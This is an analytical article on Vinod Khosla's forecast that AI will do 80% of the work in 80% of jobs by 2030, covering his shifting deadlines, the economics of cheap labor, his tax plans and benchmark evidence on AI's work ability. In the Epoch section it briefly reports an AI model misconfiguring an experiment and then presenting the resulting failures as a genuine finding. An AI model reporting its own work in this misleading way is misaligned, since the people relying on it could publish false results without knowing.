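# Vinod Khosla's forecast that AI will do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs

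## What Khosla said, and how the date moved

Vinod Khosla, an Indian-born American venture capitalist, predicts that artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs. He has made this 80/80 forecast in several forms since at least 2023, at first with a deadline of 25 years and, since 2025, with a deadline of about 2030. The forecast concerns capability, meaning what AI can do to an acceptable standard, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Khosla has separate views, with later dates, on adoption (how much employers and the public use AI) and displacement (people losing jobs, hours or pay because AI does their work). Some press coverage does not distinguish between the three.

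Khosla co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems in 1982, joined the venture firm Kleiner Perkins in 1986 and started his own firm, Khosla Ventures, in 2004, according to Albergotti (2023), in *Vinod Khosla on how AI will ‘free humanity’*. In 2019 his firm invested $50 million in OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, for a 5% stake, according to Entrepreneur India's *Vinod Khosla’s AI Vision* (2025). OpenAI was valued at $1 billion then and $780 billion in early 2026, according to Shontell (2026), in *Famed investor Vinod Khosla predicts free AI labor*. Later funding rounds have presumably diluted the 5%, but Khosla still has a large financial interest in people believing that AI will do most work. His firm also backs companies that sell AI workers, he said on Masters of Scale's *Investing in the age of AI, part 1*, a podcast episode from about May 2025. But he held the belief before he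 invested in OpenAI. In January 2012 he wrote two blog posts asking whether the world needed doctors and teachers, and he gave that forecast 25 years to come true.

### The dated record

The earliest statement in the table below comes from Albergotti's interview, which the news site Semafor published in March 2023. The next comes from Khosla's essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, which exists in two full versions and a summary, all undated.

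Royle (2024), in *Silicon Valley billionaire Vinod Khosla says AI will handle 80% of work*, quoted the essay in Fortune on September 24, 2024, with no deadline. The essay has two full versions, both titled *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*. The longer one, from Khosla Ventures, includes a 25-year deadline. The shorter one, from Khosla, has the exact words Royle quoted with no deadline attached to them, so she did not cut the 25 years. It also has the one-day working week she describes, which is missing from the longer version. The shorter version is therefore probably the original, and Khosla probably added the 25 years when he revised it. On Masters of Scale he dated the essay to "last November", which would fit a revision in November 2024.

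In his summary of the essay, Khosla spells out the ambiguous phrase "80% of 80% of all jobs" as 80% of the work in 80% of all jobs. He also leaves out the "possibly" that appears in the revised full text.

The 2030 date appears by May 2025 in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (Khosla, 2025), a slide deck with the same title as the essay. An episode of Jack Altman's podcast Uncapped, *Predicting the Future with Vinod Khosla* (Khosla and Altman, 2025), followed on July 1. The quotations from it come from a Fortune article, *Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts AI will replace 80% of jobs* (Lutz, 2025). They need some care because Fortune attached a notice that generative AI helped with the first draft, that an editor verified the information and that mistakes may occur. Khosla Ventures' page for the episode has no transcript to check the words against. The five-year deadline is fairly reliable,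 since Khosla gave much the same date in the earlier slides and on another podcast soon after.

That other podcast was People by WTF, hosted by Nikhil Kamath, co-founder of the Indian company Zerodha. New India Abroad quoted Khosla's forecast from it, and Business Today's *AI could replace 80% of jobs in 5 years* (2025) covered the conversation on August 4. Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026) is a lightly edited interview transcript, and Shibu's *This Billionaire Investor in OpenAI and Instacart* (2026), in Entrepreneur, quotes him briefly.

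| Date | Khosla's wording | Share of work | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | "80% of all jobs will be capable of being done by an AI" | 80% of whole jobs | 25 years (2048) | Albergotti, for Semafor |
| September 2024 | "80% of 80% of all jobs, maybe more" | 80% of the work in 80% of jobs | None | Khosla, essay, probable first version |
| Probably November 2024 | "over the next 25 years, possibly 80% of 80% of all jobs" | 80% of the work in 80% of jobs | 25 years (2049) | Khosla Ventures, essay, revised |
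| Undated | "80% of the work in 80% of all jobs" | The same, spelled out | 25 years | Khosla, essay summary |
| May 2025 | "80% of 80% of all non-labor"; "80% of 80% (by volume) of all human labor jobs" | The same, for professional and manual work separately | "before 2030"; "around 2030" | Khosla, slides |
| July 2025 | "any economically valuable job humans can do, AI will be able to do 80%" | 80% of the work in every job | Five years (2030) | Lutz, quoting Uncapped |
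| August 2025 | "80 percent of all jobs—AI will be able to do most of it" | Most of the work in 80% of jobs | Three to five years (2028 to 2030) | New India Abroad, quoting People by WTF |
| March 2026 | "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs" | Unclear | "about 2030" | Fortune, transcript |
| May 2026 | "AI will be able to do 80% of jobs by 2030" | 80% of whole jobs | 2030 | Shibu, for Entrepreneur |

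### From 2049 to 2030

Twenty-five years from November 2024 is 2049. About six months later Khosla's date for professional work was "before 2030", with manual work close behind.

Until then, he had repeatedly used a 25-year horizon. He gave it for AI doctors and teachers in 2012, for 80% of jobs in 2023, and for 80% of the work in 80% of jobs in 2024. These are different claims, but because the horizon stayed the same, the target date moved from 2037 to 2048 to 2049. Since May 2025, the target date has stayed fixed and the horizon has shrunk, to five years in July 2025 and "four years away" in March 2026. This makes the newer forecast much easier to hold him to. He also became more certain as the deadline approached. He wrote "possibly" in the revised essay, but by the time he spoke to Kamath he was saying "almost certainly, with no doubt".

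Khosla does not seem to have given a reason for the change, and the slides contain the new date but no argument for it. On Masters of Scale, at about the same time, he talked about following exponential curves rather than experts, and about watching AI close in on human performance since 2012, but he did not connect either to a new deadline. The nearest thing to an explanation comes from March 2023, when he told Albergotti that he stood by his 2012 forecast about doctors and teachers and that it would happen "a lot faster". Perhaps he always meant 25 years as a generous limit, though it is then strange that he repeated the figure in the essay some twenty months later.

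On a plain reading, Khosla brought his date for the same capability forward by almost two decades. In 2023 he said that jobs would be "capable of being done by an AI" in 25 years, and in March 2026 he used the same phrase with four years. The repeated wording suggests that he didn't simply switch from a date for adoption to a date for capability, which would mean his forecast had barely changed. However, one sentence in the revised essay comes closer to describing displacement, referring to AI's capacity to "disintermediate humans" from this work within 25 years.

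His date for the end of the need to work moved in parallel. In an August 2024 interview with TIME, he expected that need to disappear "in 30, 40, 50 years", so between 2054 and 2074 (Rajvanshi, *Why Vinod Khosla Is All In on AI*, September 2024). On Uncapped the following summer, he gave the date as 2040, if Lutz quotes him correctly. The March 2026 Fortune interview is consistent with that date. Asked about life in 2040, Khosla said that the need to work would go away and that today's five-year-olds were unlikely ever to look for a job. The date thus moved 14 to 34 years earlier. In the 2024 statements, the end of necessary work came 5 to 25 years after AI could do most of it, and in the later ones it comes about ten years after. He seems to have kept roughly the same gap, moving the second date earlier along with the first.

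### What the 80% is a share of

The wordings in the table differ in substance, as some arithmetic shows. One hundred jobs of 40 hours a week add up to 4,000 hours of work. If AI can do 80% of the work in 80 of those jobs, it can do 32 hours in each, or 2,560 hours in all, which is 64% of the total. No job disappears entirely, because 20 people still have a full week of work and the other 80 have eight hours each. The remaining 1,440 hours would fill 36 full-time jobs if employers could pool them.

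The sum depends heavily on that pooling. If five teachers each had one day's work left a week, one teacher could do all of it full-time. Khosla seems to have something like this in mind when he tells Rajvanshi that one teacher helped by five AI interns can do the job of five. But a hospital cannot give an oncologist's leftover day to a farm worker, and a small company with one accountant has no other accountant's work to combine with hers. The sum also assumes that the amount of work stays the same. For all eighty people to keep full-time jobs, the output of their jobs would have to grow fivefold.

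In the March 2026 interview, Khosla said "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs", probably because he had multiplied 80% by 80% without saying so. The result is 64%, or about two-thirds. Strictly, that is two-thirds of the hours, and it becomes two-thirds of the jobs only if the remaining work is pooled into fewer jobs. When Shontell quoted the passage in her newsletter, she left out "so two-thirds of all jobs", which turned it into a bigger claim, that AI will be able to do 80% of jobs outright.

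On that bigger claim, AI could do 3,200 of the 4,000 hours, and eighty people would have nothing left that only a human could do. The July 2025 quotation contains another version, in which AI can do 80% of any economically valuable job. The total is again 3,200 hours, but each of the hundred workers would still have one day of work a week. In Lutz's article the two claims appear in one quotation, joined by an ellipsis, and Khosla made a similar switch between consecutive sentences on People by WTF. He may not care much about the difference. But in everything he wrote himself (the essay, its summary and the slides), the figure is 80% of 80%. He most likely means this throughout and shortens it when he talks.

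The headline on Lutz's article claimed that AI will "replace 80% of jobs by 2030", and Business Today's headline also used "replace". Replacing jobs means displacing workers, but none of Khosla's statements in the table is about displacement, and he does not say in any of them that 80% of workers will be out of a job in 2030. A radiologist whose scans an AI could read still has a job if the hospital has not bought the system, the law requires her signature, or she now reads five times as many scans.

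### Interns first, displacement later

He does expect people to lose work, but later. On Masters of Scale he said that the years from 2025 to 2030 would "essentially look like productivity gains", and that in the 2030s displacement would grow large enough to change politics. At the Hill & Valley Forum in Washington in March 2026 he predicted "massive job dislocation" (Fortune, 2026). He asked whether new kinds of jobs would appear and answered, "Maybe, maybe not. I don't know."

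Khosla describes two limits on adoption in the essay. First, he writes that not all societies will allow AI to do what it can do, and that each country will decide this for itself, though technologists probably won't be the ones deciding. Second, he writes that adoption may be "substantially slower" than the technology because people resist change (the first version said only "slower"). In the Fortune interview, he illustrated the political limit by saying that German businesses, which have strong labor representation on their boards, are very unlikely to let AI replace jobs, while China will. He expects 2030 to 2040 to be chaotic and to go differently from country to country.

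Khosla's forecasts for physical work show the same gap between what is possible and what is in use. In his May 2025 slides, he forecast that AI could do most manual labor by around 2030. On Masters of Scale, at about the same time, he predicted that there would be a billion two-legged robots in the early 2040s, which he estimated could do more physical work than all of humanity does today. Even if a robot can pick lettuce in 2030, a great many would have to be built and sold before they replaced most field workers.

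For office and professional work, the intermediate step is what Khosla calls the AI intern, an AI that does part of a professional's work under supervision. His example on Masters of Scale is an accounting firm, where senior accountants already check the work of new graduates. They can check an AI's work too, and give it more to do as they come to trust it. A doctor could have five such interns that do most of the work under the doctor's license, with the doctor approving each diagnosis and prescription. He pointed out that an AI cannot legally diagnose and prescribe alone. He also said that in the next five years most AI workers "won't be good enough", which is why his companies sell them as interns. The transcript is machine-made and the sentence containing those words is slightly garbled, but if it is right, he said this at about the time he put "before 2030" on a slide.

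The two are consistent if the 80/80 forecast counts work that a human still has to check. The time saved then depends heavily on how long the checking takes, which Khosla's figures leave uncertain. In the revised essay, each knowledge worker starts with four or five AI interns and becomes twice as productive. Over the next decade the gain is between two and five times, with full human oversight of most critical work. Someone who is five times as productive does a 40-hour week's work in eight hours, which matches the forecast's 80%, while someone who is twice as productive needs 20 hours. If 80 of every 100 jobs are affected, doubling productivity in those jobs frees 1,600 of the 4,000 hours worked each week, or 40%, whereas the forecast implies 64%. The intern stage also runs past the new deadline of 2030, since a decade from the essay is 2034. In the March 2026 interview, four years before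 that deadline, Khosla still expected professionals to begin by training four AI interns each.

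## Khosla's economic argument: cheap labor, free expertise and redistribution

Khosla bases his economic argument on the 80/80 forecast. If AI can do most paid work, he argues, the price of that work will collapse, and so will the pay of the people who do it now. Whether those people end up richer or poorer will then depend mostly on what governments do with the gains.

In the revised Khosla Ventures essay, Khosla expects AI to make the expertise of oncologists, structural engineers and chip designers almost free, as microprocessors did for computing power. He expects robots to do the same for manual work, "maybe 5-10 years behind AI software", though he removed most of that delay in his May 2025 slides. As the need for human effort and judgment falls, he argues, labor will lose value relative to capital, and even more relative to ideas, by which he means the energy and knowledge of entrepreneurs.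 This conclusion suits his interests as a venture capitalist, but it could still be right.

In Khosla's argument, differences in pay shrink too. He asks whether a farmworker should earn the same as an oncologist if both rely on the same AI's expertise (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts education will be free*). Prices also fall, because wages make up much of what things cost. He calls this deflation and thinks it could be good if people still have an income. Unless there is new policy, he expects both abundance and growing inequality.

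### Free doctors and tutors

Khosla predicts a near-free AI tutor for every child and a near-free AI doctor for everyone, available at all hours. Education, legal help and financial advice would become government services, like roads and defense. In March 2026 he said the United States could develop a free doctor for the whole world in "two, three years", according to *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish* (Munis, 2026).

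In a Financial Times op-ed that June, reposted by Kritik Bakis as *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates* (2026), he proposed that a federal program provide medical care, tutors and legal aid after 2030 for "just a few dollars per citizen". Five dollars for each of about 340 million Americans is $1.7 billion, which might pay for some computing but hardly for blood tests, scans or drugs. According to Lichtenberg's *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%* (2026), he makes an exception for procedures such as heart surgery.

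In the essay he works out what might happen to doctors' pay. About a million US doctors earn $300,000 to $400,000 each, or roughly $350 billion a year in total. If AI made their expertise 90% cheaper, patients would have to use ten times as much of it to keep spending at $350 billion. If they used three times as much, spending would fall to $105 billion. Khosla doesn't claim to know which would happen. He writes that people won't break more legs just because orthopedic care is cheaper, but they might well use more preventive and mental health care.

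Older evidence points to much less than a tenfold rise. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which randomly assigned American families to insurance plans in the 1970s and early 1980s, found that a 10% cut in price raised the use of care by about 2%. If that held all the way down to a 90% cut, use would rise by about 60% and spending would fall to about $55 billion. This is a large extrapolation, and the experiment provides little evidence about people who can't find a doctor at any price, whom Khosla most wants to reach.

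Even a tenfold rise wouldn't protect doctors' incomes, since most of the $350 billion would go to whoever sells the AI. Americans spend about $5 trillion a year on health, and Khosla estimates that doctors' pay is only about 7% of that. For healthcare as a whole to become nearly free, AI would also have to sharply cut the cost of hospitals, nursing, drugs and administration.

### Where the $15 trillion would go

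In March 2026 Khosla applied the same reasoning to the whole economy. He said that labor accounts for $15 trillion of US gross domestic product (GDP), about half the total, and that this "will mostly go away". Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that AI would erase it "immediately", but neither he nor Lichtenberg quoted Khosla using that word.

Money that employers stop paying in wages can go to customers or to the AI's owners. Say an accountant charges $500 for a tax return and an AI can do it for $5. If many firms sell such an AI, competition pushes the price down towards $5. At that price, the accountant loses $500, the customer saves $495, and tax returns contribute $495 less to GDP. But if one firm controls the AI and charges $400, the customer saves only $100 and the firm's owners make $395, so most of the accountant's income passes to capital.

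Total GDP doesn't have to fall in either case, because the customer can spend the savings on something else, and that spending becomes someone else's income. For most of the $15 trillion to vanish, people would have to spend far less overall, perhaps because those who lost their wages have no money and those who gained would rather save. Central banks normally respond to such a slump by lowering interest rates, but Khosla doubts in the essay that this will work as well as it used to.

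The same question matters for taxes. In *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief from the research organization RAND, Wenger (2026) concludes that AI's effect on federal revenue depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether firms charge monopoly prices for AI. This points to a tension in Khosla's plan, which needs fierce competition to make services nearly free but also large profits to tax. He expects both. He writes that no single company is likely to monopolize AI, and in the op-ed he predicts "enormous corporate wealth". Both could happen in different parts of the economy (cheap AI doctors and very profitable chipmakers, say), but money that customers save through lower prices is not profit that the government can tax.

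### What $10,000 would buy in 2040

Khosla has made several predictions about how much a dollar will buy. The table shows how fast prices would have to fall for each to come true.

| Date | Prediction | Time allowed | Fall in prices needed each year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably November 2024 | $40,000 will buy more than $400,000 does now | 25 years or more | Up to 9% | Khosla Ventures |
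| August 2025 | $10,000 will buy what $50,000 does now | 25 years (2050) | 6% | Entrepreneur India |
| March 2026 | $30,000 will buy more than $100,000 does now | 14 years (2040) | 8% | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| March 2026 | $10,000 could buy more than $100,000 does now | 14 years (2040) | 15% | Lichtenberg |

The two figures from March 2026 come from articles that Fortune published on the same day about the same interview. US consumer prices fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, or nearly 7% a year for four years. Either of Khosla's figures would require a faster fall for fourteen years. In the op-ed, he expects the economy to be "deflationary by 2035". If prices did not start falling until then, they would have to drop 21% a year to reach one figure by 2040, or 37% a year to reach the other.

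He would answer that prices fell in the Depression because people couldn't afford to buy, whereas AI would make goods cheaper to produce. That is a real difference, but in both cases debts are hard to repay when incomes fall. Someone with a mortgage of $2,000 a month owes $24,000 a year, and if her income is $10,000, cheap groceries won't enable her to pay it.

Housing is also the hardest price to bring down. It takes about a third of the average American household's spending. For a household that spends $100,000 a year, that is about $33,000, so even if everything else were free, neither $10,000 nor $30,000 would cover it at today's prices. Lichtenberg includes the house in what $10,000 would buy, so housing would have to become at least 70% cheaper. Robots could cut the cost of building, but they can't make more land in central San Francisco, and people who spend less on other things can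 bid more for it. The best argument for Khosla's claim may be that people who no longer commute to a job can live where land is cheap. Khosla's essay says he expects AI to help find scarce materials such as copper and steel, but that doesn't solve the problem of location.

### Bottlenecks, demand and new work

Many economists doubt that wages must fall as AI becomes more capable. The labor economist David Autor argued in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that when machines take over some tasks in a job, the tasks they can't do often become more valuable. In his example, the number of US cash machines quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, yet there were slightly more bank tellers in 2010 than in 1980, partly because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.

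The argument depends on how much demand grows when prices fall. Suppose a service costs $100 and AI takes over $80 worth of the work for almost nothing. Each sale still requires $20 of human work, so employers need more human work than before if customers buy more than five times as much at the lower price, and less if sales grow by less than that.

Khosla replies that demand runs out. A company doesn't need ten times as many audits because audits are cheap, and nobody has more than 24 hours a day for entertainment. He accepts that cheaper labor may increase hiring for a while, but expects supply to exceed demand in most sectors eventually. His argument seems right for audits, but less so for the economy as a whole, since a company that saves on audits can spend the money on something else.

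That something else could be new kinds of work. Autor and three colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about six in ten American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) that automation takes tasks away from workers but also makes the economy richer, which raises demand for the tasks they still do, and that new tasks appear in which people have an advantage. The worst technology for workers, in this account, is one only slightly cheaper than they are, because it replaces them without making anyone much richer. AI that cuts costs by 90% would at least avoid that problem.

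ITIF (2026), a report from a technology policy think tank, argues that most displaced workers will move to other occupations, as they did in earlier waves of automation. Khosla thinks history is a poor guide. Agriculture employed over 40% of American workers in 1900 and 4% in 1970, but that change took three generations, and he expects AI to move much faster. AI may also surpass people at the new tasks, in which case retraining would no longer help. Still, in the essay he allows for new jobs over the next 5 to 20 years, and in the op-ed he predicts that by 2035, 50 million Americans, more than a quarter of the workforce, could be working as "micro-entrepreneurs", with AI doing their accounts and marketing.

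Some formal models do support him. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), arranged human tasks by complexity and let machines work their way up. If there are always enough harder tasks left, wages may rise forever. If there is a hardest task and machines reach it, wages collapse, and they can fall earlier if automation runs ahead of investment. In Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), where computers can do all valuable work, wages end up tied to the cost of the computing that would replace a person, and labor's share of national income shrinks towards zero. (A tiny share of an enormous economy could still be a decent wage.)

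These results fit what Khosla says about 2040 better than what he says about 2030. The 80/80 forecast leaves 36% of working hours to people, and in most of these models the remaining human work keeps wages up. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models a milder case than Khosla's as its "extreme" scenario for 2030, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Growth reaches 15% a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Workers' total income would still rise if the economy grew by more than a third over the period, but that would do little for those without jobs. In the paper's modest scenario, unemployment rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. The Anthropic Institute, whose parent company sells AI, published the paper, though the paper presents its scenarios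 as possibilities, not forecasts.

Wall Street had a similar debate in February 2026, after Citrini Research, a financial newsletter, published a scenario for 2028 in which unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index falls 38% from its peak. In the scenario, AI raises output, but spending collapses because machines don't buy holidays or restaurant meals. The Dow Jones index fell more than 800 points on the Monday after the essay circulated. The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that demand for software engineers was up 11% on the year, and that productivity shocks had historically raised output and real incomes, as Lichtenberg reported. The hiring figure is decent evidence about early 2026 but weak evidence about 2028, and Citrini offered only a hypothetical scenario. Khosla agrees with Citrini that lost wages could cause deflation. He also agrees with Citadel that people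 could end up better off, but only if governments share out the gains.

### From basic income to a new tax code

Khosla says in the essay that he was already speculating about abundance and income disparity in 2014. By 2024 his main remedy for inequality was universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no work requirement. Royle's article in Fortune (2024) presented UBI as Khosla's only solution, but Khosla is more tentative in the revised essay, where he writes that UBI "may be the best equalizer" and warns against taking drastic national measures too early.

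He has since moved towards taxes and public ownership. At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in 2025, he suggested putting 10% of every public company into a national pool for the people, according to The American Bazaar. In February 2026 he posted that the US could stop taxing 125 million people at no net cost by taxing capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares) like ordinary income and closing some loopholes, as TechSpot reported. In March he set the exemption threshold at $100,000, starting in 2030, and also suggested a wealth fund like Norway's, taxes on robots and AI, and UBI. *Vinod Khosla thinks future presidential candidates should run on removing income tax* (Gioino, 2026) covered the idea as a campaign promise.

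In the June op-ed, Khosla sets the threshold at $75,000, partly because about 75 million Americans earn less than that and pay income tax, roughly as many as voted for Donald Trump. The new tax on capital gains would start after 2028 and raise about $400 billion a year, which would go first to people whose jobs AI had affected. Refunding the 75 million would cost about $75 billion, or $1,000 each on average. The June plan is probably an improvement on the March one, in which the tax cut used up the capital gains revenue. People who have lost their jobs have no wages to tax, so an income tax exemption does little for them. *Refounding America*, Khosla's article for the technology site The Information, opens with almost the same sentence as the op-ed, so they are probably two versions of one piece.

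His revenue figure of $400 billion a year looks high. The top federal rate is 37% on ordinary income and 20% on long-term gains, a gap of 17 points. Raising $400 billion from that gap would take about $2.4 trillion of gains a year, and Americans realized about $2 trillion in 2021, an exceptional year. Higher rates also lead investors to sell less, because they pay the tax only when they sell. In 2021 the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model estimated that a top rate of 39.6% on gains would lose $33 billion over ten years. It would instead raise $113 billion, or about $11 billion a year, if Congress also stopped heirs from escaping tax on gains made before they inherit, a change Khosla's op-ed does not mention. His plan covers more people and ends other tax breaks, so it should raise more than that, but $400 billion a year is about 35 times as much.

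The next table shows how much each of about 260 million American adults would get if Khosla's figures were right and the money were split equally, and compares that amount with a UBI of $1,000 a month.

| Item | Amount a year | Per adult |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gains taxed as ordinary income | $400 billion | $1,500 |
| 20% tax on AI computing and robot labor, within five years of 2030 | $150 billion to $200 billion | $600 to $800 |
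| All his measures by the late 2030s, if AI disruption is high | Almost $1 trillion | $3,800 |
| Cost of a UBI of $1,000 a month | $3.1 trillion | $12,000 |

So the plan can't pay for a UBI, though it could pay for help to a smaller group. If 20 million people lost their jobs, $400 billion would give each of them $20,000 a year. Spread over 60 million, it would be less than $7,000. The fall in prices he predicts doesn't fix this. Giving every adult what $100,000 buys today would take $26 trillion of goods and services at today's prices, when the whole US economy produces about $31 trillion. If the economy grew by 5% a year, the rate he uses in the essay, it would be about twice as large by 2040, and the payments would still take over 40% of its output.

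The government would also lose revenue as wages fell. Taxes on labor bring in about two-thirds of federal revenue by Wenger's count and three-quarters by Brookings', or more than $3 trillion a year. If most labor income disappeared, Khosla's trillion dollars wouldn't replace the lost revenue, let alone pay for anything new, unless profits grew enormously and the government taxed them well. Wenger expects a much smaller change, with AI displacing 10% to 15% of working hours over 15 years. In another RAND study, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, Price and Suresh (2026) accept that a universal income could keep people spending if displaced workers don't find jobs, but warn that it would need a robust source of funding.

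Similar ideas have become common. In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper that also included a public wealth fund, which Fortune (2026) took as a sign that Khosla's thinking was spreading in Silicon Valley. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a bill from that summer would tax AI tokens, the units of text that models process, and spend the money on construction and care jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists token taxes, robot taxes, equal taxation of labor and capital, and public ownership among the options. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), the Tax Foundation, a think tank, is skeptical that AI calls for a new tax system. Other critics of Khosla's plan worry that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment or drive wealth abroad.

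Khosla sees politics as the main obstacle. In July 2026 Elon Musk predicted that money won't matter by 2036, and Khosla replied that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance", according to *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Governments could prevent this abundance by keeping AI out of the work, as a New York bill would do by banning it from giving medical or legal advice. They could also fail to share the gains, in which case Khosla expects voters to "revoke capitalism". When he presented his tax plan at the Hill & Valley Forum, Senator Maria Cantwell, a fellow panelist, replied that Congress is "a little better at the near term".

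## Whether AI can do the work: tests on paid tasks, medicine and tutoring

The free doctors, falling prices and new tax code that Khosla describes all depend on AI being able to do the work. Since 2025, three studies have tested this by giving AI models real professional work and comparing the results with what people produce. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, in which Khosla's firm is an investor, used separate tasks from 44 occupations. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, used whole freelance projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried to hand some of its staff's work to AI.

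All three tests have newer scores. OpenAI published those for GDPval, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the freelance figures, and Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra*, gives Epoch's.

| Test | Work | Human standard | Graders | First score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 graded tasks from a set of 1,320 | An experienced professional's version | Experts in the same occupation, comparing unlabeled work | 47.6% as good or better (2025) | 84.9% (April 2026) |
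| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | The freelancer's version, and what a reasonable client would accept | Three trained evaluators, by majority vote | 2.5% of projects (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Epoch's test | 11 tasks from Epoch's own work | What Epoch expects of employees | People, by hand, with a checklist | 65% of the checklist, no task passed (October 2026) | 82% of the checklist, no task passed (November 2026) |

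### Why the scores are so far apart

A GDPval task takes an expert seven hours on average. The score is how often graders prefer the AI's version to the expert's or call it a tie, so two equally good experts would score a little over 50% against each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, well above the typical expert. But the score isn't the share of work that an employer could use, because an AI can lose with a good report or win against a bad one. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

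The tasks also cover the more convenient part of each job. Patwardhan and colleagues chose mostly digital occupations and left out work that needs proprietary software, conversations with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. They gave the models full instructions, and performance fell when they gave less context. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval picks fields by their share of the economy rather than by where the best models are most useful. But a broad selection is better for judging a forecast about 80% of all jobs, and GDPval's is still fairly narrow, at 44 of more than 800 occupations.

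The freelance projects include 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio and data analysis. They took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. The best agent in 2025, Manus, completed about six of the 240 projects. These were cheap ones, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had completed about 38.

More generous test conditions probably also raised the score. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticize the first one's work. It also raised the spending limit per project from $30 to $150 for Fable 5, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. A real employer could do all this too, so the higher score is the fairer one. But $150 is three-quarters of what the median project cost with a human.

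The kind of work seems to explain the gap between tasks and projects better than the popular explanation, which is that errors compound. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time will get all the steps of a ten-step project right only 35% of the time. This surely happens, but it can't be the main reason here, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing and web search, whereas most of their own projects require an AI to look at or listen to what it has made and fix it. In the first round, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI's submissions and missing parts in 36%. One video was eight seconds long when the client had asked for eight minutes. More recently, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture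 of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered with the picture was crude and looked nothing like it.

AI is getting better at operating software, another weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, up from 65.7% for its predecessor. But ordinary office requests still go wrong. The software company Zapier tests AI agents in small simulated companies and checks only the records they leave behind. Its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* shows that the best model scored 43% on human resources tasks.

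### What counts as 80% of the work

Epoch's results come closest to Khosla's "80% of the work." Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the checklist in November 2026, but none of the six models Hong and colleagues tested met the employee standard on any task. Meeting 82% of the checklist would amount to doing 80% of the work if an employee could supply the missing 18% in a fifth of the time the whole task usually takes. Hong and colleagues warn against assuming this, because the models may be meeting the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs gave no answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about those models. An employee would have to catch that mistake and rerun the experiment to avoid publishing a false result.

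However, the finding that no task passed understates how useful AI is at Epoch. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that AI can already do leaves those it is likely to fail. The test was also small, with 11 tasks, all from one research organization (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

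I would not read the freelance score of 15.8% as strong evidence against 2030 either.

The success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in just under eight months, multiplying the odds of success by seven. If the odds kept growing that fast, AI would complete 80% of the projects by about the middle of 2027. The date is unreliable because there are only two measurements, and the method changed between them. But the forecast could come true for freelance projects by 2030 even if progress were much slower.

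### Physical work

Khosla's forecast includes farm workers and assembly-line workers, and it can't reach 80% of jobs without physical jobs like theirs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has no category for physical jobs, but its groups for food preparation, cleaning, farming, construction, repair, production and transport add up to about 53 million of 154 million employees in May 2024, or 35%. Adding care aides, guards and similar workers brings the share to about 44%. Even the lower count leaves only 65% of jobs, so AI can't do most of the work in 80% of jobs unless robots do much of it.

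The evidence on robots is thinner. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained.

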